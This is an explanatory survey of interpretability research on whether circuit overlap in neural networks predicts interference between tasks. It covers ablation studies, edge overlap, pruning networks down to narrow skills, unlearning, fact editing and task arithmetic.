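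Neuron circuits also leave out about 96% of the top-scoring neurons for a typical prompt, and they contain less than 1% of a model's neurons overall. The omitted top-scoring neurons vary from prompt to prompt, and the ablation doesn't test whether they interfere with other tasks. The gift task is an exception because removing its neuron circuit had no effect on it. Attention heads may perform most of that task, and a search limited to MLP neurons can't find them.

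Superposition might explain why neurons recur so rarely, since one neuron can take part in several features. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a larger set of features, with few active at once. Circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits, with an average gap of 28.3% of normal accuracy against 29.7% for neurons. But they were only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt, so in this model, switching to features did not produce circuits that were both specific and consistent.

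### The parts that cause the damage

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's MLP blocks, and three are attention heads. One of the heads is an "attention sink", which directs 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the prompt. The other two attend to the words that matter for each task. Components like these seem to be general-purpose, so two tasks can both use them without sharing a sub-step. Removing them could still harm both tasks, so overlap may be a better guide to interference than to reuse.

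Li and Subramani also removed the shared and unshared parts of each pair of circuits separately, this time counting only heads and blocks that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared part did the most harm on five of the six tasks. But removing the parts that belonged to only one circuit usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task.

This appears to be interference from components that the circuits don't share. The strict cut-off may explain some of it, because a component that appeared for 99% of another task's prompts would count as absent from that task's circuit.

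Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition but by only 25% on the other tasks. The addition circuit therefore has a fairly separate and essential part, although it otherwise resembles the other tasks' circuits. A single overlap score for the whole circuit would not show this, and someone who wanted to disable addition would do better to target that part than the whole circuit.

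The overlap between two circuits also depends on the search method, which limits what overlap can predict. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks (0.56). For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an IoU of only 0.16. Yet both methods gave much larger specificity gaps for neurons than for heads and blocks, so the effect of granularity is more reliable than the overlap between any two particular circuits.

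### Edge overlap and transfer between tasks

Edges should give a finer measure of overlap than heads and blocks, since two tasks can use the same component through different connections. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, from October 2026, compares edge IoU with cross-task faithfulness for ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Some tasks test language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Others require arithmetic in digits or in number words. Control tasks use the same formulas but require no calculation, such as spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words. In the main experiments, each circuit contains the top 2.5% of edges.

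Edge overlap was low for most pairs. It was relatively high between arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words, and between the two tasks that convert formulas into words and back. Arithmetic overlapped less with spelling out, although the prompts for both contain the same formulas. Edge IoU therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

Faithfulness scores provide information that IoU can't. The table lists them for three of the tasks in Qwen3-8B. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model.

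| Circuit kept | Score on arithmetic | Score on spelling out | Score on verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The spelling circuit does arithmetic 80% as well as the arithmetic circuit, and the verb circuit does it 40% as well, but the arithmetic circuit is useless for verbs. This asymmetry varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B, the verb circuit scores only 0.02 on arithmetic, while the arithmetic circuit scores 0.41.

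The study concludes that language and arithmetic are largely dissociated in these models. The scores of arithmetic circuits on grammar support this better than the scores of grammar circuits on arithmetic. A more demanding comparison also supports the conclusion. Models had to find the part of a formula to calculate first ("2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5") and the head word of the lowest phrase in a short sentence. Both tasks require working out how the parts of an expression group together, but in Qwen3-8B each circuit did poorly on the other's task. The formula circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit, and the sentence circuit scored 0.18 on formulas, compared with 0.57 for the formula circuit.

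Some of the apparent transfer between tasks is also an artefact of circuit size and scoring. The spelling circuits did worse on other tasks when the researchers used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task, probably because the larger versions contained edges that spelling didn't need. The grammar circuits seemed to do part of the formula-parsing task, but most of their scores fell when the researchers scored the whole answer instead of its first token.

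None of these experiments tests grammar after removing the arithmetic circuit. They show that arithmetic circuits can't do grammar, but the two abilities might still depend on some of the same edges. The study suggests that a few edges could be important to several tasks, in which case a low IoU would not mean the tasks are independent.

### Different versions of the same task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports more comparisons, but only between versions of the same task. The researchers changed one thing at a time, such as the number of people in the gift task, the wording of a sum, or whether people were identified by names or letters. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, keeping the top 5% of edges, and compared 136 pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

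For each kind of change in each model, the average IoU was between 0.30 and 0.66. Random circuits of this size would have an IoU of 0.026, and circuits found on two halves of the same data had an IoU of 0.58. Many versions of a task therefore had circuits nearly as similar as the method could detect.

A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower on the other version than that version's own circuit did, by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, so overlap did not distinguish the two groups. The median was lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, but some pairs with even less overlap transferred in both. In Llama, for example, the circuits for adding two and three numbers had an IoU of 0.36, and each did the other's task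 as well as that task's own circuit.

One-way transfer was especially clear in a memory task, in which the model reads a list of eight objects in eight boxes and then has to name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the first and last objects had an IoU of 0.41. The last-object circuit scored 1.22 on the first object, higher than the first-object circuit's 0.80. (A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.) The first-object circuit scored 0.27 on the last object, compared with 0.93 for the last-object circuit. The circuits for the third and last objects had an IoU of 0.46, and transfer between them failed in both directions, but by very different amounts. The last-object circuit scored 0.96 on the third object, compared with 1.08 for the third-object circuit. The third-object circuit scored only 0.39 on the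 last object, compared with 0.93 for the last-object circuit.

IoM doesn't help here, because the circuits all have the same number of edges. For example, the first-object and last-object circuits each contain about 58% of the other's edges, and no symmetric score can show which of the two will work on the other's prompts.

An experiment with mixed data shows that changing a few edges can greatly change a circuit's performance. In Llama, the circuits for sums and for objects in boxes had an IoU of 0.26, ten times the chance level, yet each performed poorly on the other's task. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the box prompts with sums and searched again. Circuits for neighbouring mixtures had IoUs of 0.79 to 0.89, so the new circuit shared most of its edges with the old one, but its score on sums rose from 5.8% to 87.1%. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, a single circuit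 scored 89.8% on sums and 85.1% on boxes.

This result also makes it harder to decide what to compare. A circuit that does well on all its prompts may combine two mechanisms, so its overlap with another circuit would mix the overlaps of both. To avoid this, the researchers sort the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt, keep the edges that account for 99% of that prompt's total score, and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar edges. They then find a separate circuit for each group.

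When prompts from different tasks were mixed, the method formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task. It also mostly separated the versions in the seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random groups. Sorting prompts this way can prevent the worst mixtures, but subtler ones will remain.

### Disjoint sets of attention heads

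Transfer between circuits is only indirect evidence of interference. Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, measured interference directly and varied how they chose the components. In models that answer questions about images, they looked for the attention heads behind four skills: counting, judging positions, comparing sizes and comparing distances. They scored each head by replacing its output with its output on an altered image that had a different answer, then measuring how far the model's answer shifted.

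Their measure of separability resembles the specificity gap. It is the effect of disturbing a skill's heads on that skill minus the largest, rather than the average, effect on the other skills, after correcting for the effect of disturbing random heads. They disturbed the heads by replacing their outputs with those from the altered image, and also by setting the outputs to zero or reversing them. The table compares four ways of choosing heads in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL.

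| Heads chosen for a skill | Can two skills share a head? | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 with the highest scores | Yes | −4.69 |
| The same 20, minus any chosen for another skill | No | 8.40 |
| Those scoring at least 1.5 times as high for this skill as for any other | No | 23.54 |
| The same, with the ratio tuned for each skill | Possibly | 28.40 |

With the top 20 heads, disturbing one skill typically harmed another skill even more. Removing the shared heads raised separability by 13 points, which is good evidence that overlap contributes to interference. But separability differs by 15 points between the second and third rules, even though both give disjoint sets of heads, at least at the same token positions. The second rule ignores a head's smaller contributions. A head outside the top 20 for counting can still matter to counting, so disturbing it as part of the positioning set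 harms counting too. Many such contributions can remain even when the overlap after a cut-off is zero.

Li and Li chose the ratios to make separability as high as possible, but they tested the heads on different questions. Their result shows that these models contain fairly separate heads for each skill, but it doesn't show that the most important heads for a skill are separate. The same approach gave separability scores of 32.58 in Qwen3-VL and 20.03 in Gemma-4, well above those of three earlier methods.

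The separation was less dependable on new kinds of question. When questions required two skills at once, the approach did worse on average in Gemma-4 than each of the three earlier methods. Two skills can also look separate in one answer format and interfere in another. Heads chosen using written-out answers had a separability of 40.06 on questions with written-out answers, but only 6.67 when the model had to answer with a letter. Choosing heads using both formats gave more even scores of 32.53 for written-out answers and 14.91 for letters.

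### How well overlap predicts interference

High overlap in heads and MLP blocks suggests that removing one circuit will harm other tasks. But nearly every pair of circuits overlaps heavily at this level, so the overlap can't show which tasks are most at risk. Overlap in neurons or sparse features predicts harm better, since circuits that share almost none of them are much more specific, but low overlap doesn't rule out substantial damage to other tasks. Edge IoU can sort tasks into broad families but predicts transfer between related tasks poorly. How well it predicts interference is uncertain, because neither edge study removed one task's circuit and measured the harm to another.

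Cross-task ablation at the level of neurons or features is the best available measure of interference. Researchers should run it in both directions, compare it with a random ablation of the same size and type, and report the worst-affected task as well as the average. Cross-task faithfulness is useful for the separate question of whether two circuits do the same job.

A fair test of whether overlap predicts interference would hold the granularity, search method and circuit size fixed, then correlate, across pairs of tasks, the overlap between the two circuits with the damage that removing one circuit does to the other task. Li and Subramani already have the data for a first estimate at the level of nodes, with 15 pairs of tasks in each of five models. For edges, someone would first have to run the ablations.

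## Does less sharing make a network easier to understand and change?

Overlap is only a rough guide to interference, but less sharing might still make a network easier to understand and change. Whether it does depends on whether a researcher wants to explain one behaviour, describe the whole network, or edit or remove one ability. Sharing can help with one of these aims and hinder another.

Suppose a network performs ten tasks of five steps each, and one of the steps, copying a word, is the same in all ten. If the tasks share a single copying mechanism, a complete description of the network has 41 parts (10 × 4 + 1). If each task has its own, the description has 50 parts, and ten of them describe copying. But removing the shared mechanism to disable one task also breaks the other nine. Sharing that comes from compression has the same drawback and doesn't shorten the description, because an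 edge that serves ten unrelated computations needs ten explanations.

| | Explaining one behaviour | Describing the whole network | Editing or removing one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sharing from reuse | Explanations of common parts carry over from other tasks | Fewer parts to explain | Changes spill over to every task that needs the part |
| High sharing from compression | Researchers first have to separate unrelated meanings | No saving | Changes spill over to unrelated tasks |
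| Low sharing, reuse view | Researchers can study the behaviour alone | The same step may appear many times | Changes stay local but may miss a duplicate |
| Low sharing, compression view | Researchers can mostly study it alone, though features may still interfere | More parts, each with one meaning | Changes stay mostly local |

The last column has better evidence than the other two. For example, weight-sparse training made circuits smaller, but nobody measured how much those circuits overlap.

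### Explaining one behaviour and the whole network

The circuits for "her" and "his" in the sentences about a princess and a prince have 95 parts in common, so explaining both predictions takes 215 parts instead of 310. The two explanations can be combined only if a model that keeps both sets of parts still makes the original prediction for each sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build a description of a whole network by merging explanations in this way, but they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough.

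Decomposing only what a network uses on certain texts takes less compute than decomposing the whole network. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) adapts VPD to do this. The method looks for the parts the network needs on the chosen texts and puts the rest of each weight matrix into one catch-all part. On the chosen texts, an adversary can weaken the catch-all part, so the other parts have to reproduce the model's predictions without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all part stays at full strength. The ordinary text is necessary because the chosen texts alone don't determine how a part should respond to anything else.

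They tried the method on CSS, the language that styles web pages, in the same 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq's team had decomposed. The method used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts instead of 9,972. A model made of only these parts predicted CSS much as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On English and every other programming language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to keep predicting one word, such as "the" in English.

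A researcher can therefore isolate an ability even if its circuit overlaps heavily with others. Removing the ability is harder, because the model also uses many of the 1,638 parts on other text, and deleting them all would damage much more than CSS. A researcher could have predicted this damage from an overlap score, but not how well the CSS-only model works. However, the team found some parts that rarely matter outside CSS, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such parts made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages.

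Vigouroux and Sharkey also trained a network with two attention layers to copy a number, often switching off one layer or the other during training so that each learned to do the whole task. The two layers share no attention weights. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts, because one version of the mechanism is enough to reproduce the output. A sign of this problem is that removing a part does more harm in the extracted circuit than in the full model, where the duplicate can still do the work. The CSS decomposition showed preliminary signs of this problem too. If it did miss duplicates, someone trying to erase the model's CSS ability could remove the entire extracted circuit and still leave some of that ability behind.

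### Cutting a network down to one skill

If each skill had its own neurons, one could turn a general network into a specialist by deleting the neurons for other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a synthetic task. The input has six control bits and 18 task bits. Each control bit selects a different three task bits, and the network must output whether the number of 1s among the selected bits is odd. The networks learned all six subtasks and two combinations, one using the first three control bits together and the other using the last three.

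The team scored each hidden neuron by how much removing it changed the loss on the first combination, then deleted neurons in order from lowest score to highest. Accuracy fell quickly. Another 1,000 training steps could restore it, which is too few to learn the combination from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. But even when the team pruned as far as the first combination allowed, retraining could often bring back some of the second.

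The two combinations use different task bits, which suggests compression. But both may end with the same step of combining three intermediate answers, so reuse is also possible.

The combinations were more entangled from some random starting points than from others, and in some networks pruning permanently removed the second one. These networks would be ideal for testing an overlap score because they differ in entanglement but not in task or design. The team measured how much each neuron mattered to each subtask, so one could compute the weighted Jaccard for each network and check whether it predicts how much of the second combination survives. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

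Michaud and colleagues found that they could separate the skills by training the network further on the first combination with a penalty called the group lasso:

R = Σ √(Σ w²)

The inner sum runs over the weights of one neuron and the outer sum over all neurons. Two neurons whose squared weights each sum to 25 add 5 + 5 = 10 to the penalty, while a single neuron whose squared weights sum to 50 adds only about 7.1. The penalty therefore pushes the network to concentrate a skill in a few neurons and shrink the weights of the rest to zero. Afterwards, the team could delete more neurons without losing the first combination, and retraining no longer recovered the second combination at any level of pruning.

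Researchers tried to strip the language model Llama-3.2-1B down to its ability to predict Python code. Deleting the MLP neurons with the lowest estimated importance raised the loss quickly, and more training on Python brought it back down. But after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well, so the importance scores evidently did not identify a set of "Python neurons" worth keeping.

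This may mean that the skill is spread throughout the network, or that retraining repairs so much that the choice of neurons hardly matters. The scores were also rough, correlating only moderately with the actual effect of removing a neuron. The team cautions that its greedy pruning was simple and that a better method might separate skills more cleanly. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unknown which other abilities were lost. They also did not measure how much the neurons for Python overlap with those for other text.

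Training a specialist from scratch avoids the problem, but it doesn't always work. In another version of the synthetic task, the combination covered 16 bits. Of 40 networks trained on the combination and its four subtasks, 27 learned the combination. None of the 40 trained on the combination alone did, even after two billion examples. The team admits that this task is contrived, but it shows how a network could need broad training to acquire a narrow skill.

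### Removing knowledge from more and less entangled models

An ideal test of whether less sharing makes removal easier would vary the network and keep the data and the removal method the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used selective gradient masking, which steers learning about biology into reserved weights, for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They then left the reserved weights in place, rather than deleting them, and applied three standard unlearning methods that used no information about the routing.

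The first method trains the model to do worse on biology and better on everything else. The second trains it only on other subjects while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third pushes the model's internal signals towards random directions when it processes biology. The researchers compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With the first and third methods, models with at least 60% routed training had about a quarter of the ordinary model's damage on other subjects. With the second, the damage was about 1.3 times smaller than the ordinary model's, and the margins of error overlapped.

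This is the most direct evidence that separation makes a network easier to change. However, Wybitul and colleagues measured entanglement by comparing the models' final-layer activity on biology and other texts, so the result is not direct evidence about edges. Routing also concentrates biology in a few known places, which could make it easier to remove even if the amount of sharing stayed the same. Finding circuits for biology and for other subjects in all six models would show whether edge overlap falls along with the damage.

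The damage from a shared part also depends on how it combines with other parts. Suppose an unwanted answer requires neurons A and B, and a useful ability requires only B. Disabling A removes the answer and spares the ability. If instead either neuron alone can produce the unwanted answer, removing the answer requires disabling both, which also removes the ability. The circuits are {A, B} and {B} in both cases, so the node IoU is 1/2 each time and doesn't show whether the answer can be removed without losing the ability.

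*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this logic to plan the removal. It finds one circuit for the knowledge to remove and another for the abilities to keep, translates both into AND and OR gates, and uses a logic solver to look for settings that break the first circuit and preserve the second. Neurons with no consistent setting are in conflict. The method trains the conflicting neurons on both forgetting and preserving, and trains the neurons needed only for the unwanted knowledge on forgetting. In tests on hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks, and on toxic answers, it removed more and preserved more than earlier methods that locate neurons without sorting them.

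### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers who edit single facts in a model long assumed that they should first find where the model stores a fact and then change the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using causal tracing to locate 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923, and adding noise to the subject's name lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original signal at a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers are thought to carry.

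If location mattered, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. At layer 6, where the editing method normally makes its changes, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In tests of other kinds of edit, including erasing and amplifying facts, tracing was related to success for one kind, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

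One possible reason is that a strong new signal from one layer can outweigh what other layers add to the residual stream. The edit then changes the answer without removing the old fact.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) examined this difference using models in which they knew where the information was. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorise personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, and no two groups shared any weights. The aim was then to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three. A good unlearning method should mostly change the weights assigned to the groups to be forgotten. Its precision would be 1 if it changed only those weights and 0.5 if it changed weights indiscriminately.

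For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three leading methods did much better than chance. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the simple method, but after the researchers briefly retrained the models on other invented people, more of the forgotten addresses resurfaced with the leading methods than with the simple one. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO held up as well as the simple method.

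So editing the right location may matter little for changing an answer, but more for making the change last. The informed method also had an unusual advantage, because the network stored information about the people to forget and the people to remember in separate weights. Knowing the location might help much less if the two groups shared weights, and an overlap score could show whether they do.

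Properties of a circuit other than sharing matter too. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, used circuits to compute a score before unlearning, and this score separated examples that are easy to remove from those that are hard to remove. The easy examples used short pathways in the early and middle layers, while the hard ones used longer pathways that reached the late layers.

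### Editing through decomposed weights

Decomposing a network's weights gives researchers smaller units to edit than neurons or layers. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They replaced the part's write direction with one that strongly favours the letter "o", which turned every emoticon into a surprised face.

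They compared this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small added matrix. LoRA with 947 training examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With ten examples, it did better than the manual edit only on the text near the emoticons, which it was trained to preserve. The team calls the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few parts dealt only with them. An overlap score would have predicted few side effects, since they picked the task for its lack of sharing.

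A later case study used the same parts to destroy the model's ability to predict German. It only rescaled 16 parts related to German, without changing any directions. The training mistakenly protected English but no other language, and the edit often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. Most of the parts' labels referred to foreign languages in general, which explained the damage. Rescaling only the part labelled as German, which meant training a single number, spared French and Spanish. It still damaged Italian, and a closer look showed that the part also responds to Italian.

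Training the single number on about four German tokens was enough to reduce German performance to chance with little harm to English. LoRA needed 32 tokens, though the decomposition had already used German text. The labels served as an informal measure of sharing. Counting the parts that German shares with each of the other languages might have revealed the problem with Italian in advance.

Vigouroux and Sharkey edited two closely related memories, the completion of "import numpy as" with "np" and of "import pandas as" with "pd". In the four-layer model, they matched 69 parts between a joint decomposition and separate ones, of which 18 belonged to numpy, 19 to pandas and 32 to both, for an IoU of 0.46. In a 12-layer model, they could nevertheless erase either completion by removing the parts specific to it, with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the write directions within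 two pairs of parts, which made the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np".

Having some parts of its own seems to be enough for each completion to be edited cleanly, no matter how many other parts the completions share. But these are short memorised phrases, and broader knowledge will probably be harder to edit. The overlap figure also depends on the decomposition. The same two prompts use 77 parts in the targeted version but 1,708 in the full one, partly because the targeted method can merge parts that always act together on the chosen prompts.

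### Combining changes to the weights

Task arithmetic is a way to combine the results of fine-tuning a model separately on several tasks. Each task has a task vector, τ = θ′ − θ, where θ are the original weights and θ′ are the weights after fine-tuning on that task. Adding several task vectors to the original weights should give a model that can do all the tasks, and subtracting one should remove the model's ability to do that task. This works perfectly if the weights are disentangled, meaning that each task vector affects the output only on its own task's inputs.

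For small changes, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, reduce this to a simple condition. Task B does not disturb task A if

τ_B · ∇f(x) = 0

for every input x from task A, where ∇f(x) shows how the output responds to each weight. They prove that the condition holds if the two tasks use separate features, but they add that this is rare in practice.

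Separate features are sufficient to prevent interference between tasks, but not necessary. Suppose tasks A and B use the same two weights, and the gradient of A's output with respect to those weights is (1, 1). If fine-tuning on B changes the weights by (1, −1), the two effects on A's output cancel, so there is no interference despite complete overlap. With the same overlap, a change of (1, 1) would shift A's output by 2.

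The team therefore adds a penalty during fine-tuning instead of trying to separate the features. The penalty pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles and a length of 1. They argue that this limits the size of the changes and makes those for different tasks likely to be nearly perpendicular. In the largest of three image models, adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of a model that combined eight tasks from 84.1% to 88.2%. The penalty also helped remove a task. When the team fine-tuned only the attention layers and then subtracted a task vector, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 14.7%, compared with 24.9% without the penalty, while accuracy on a control task was about one point lower.

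The combined model did about as well as eight models fine-tuned separately with the same penalty, which the team takes as a sign that the tasks barely interfere. But judging by the team's figures, those separate models averaged only about 88%, compared with about 94% without the penalty. Some of the interference seems to have disappeared because the models learned less about each task.
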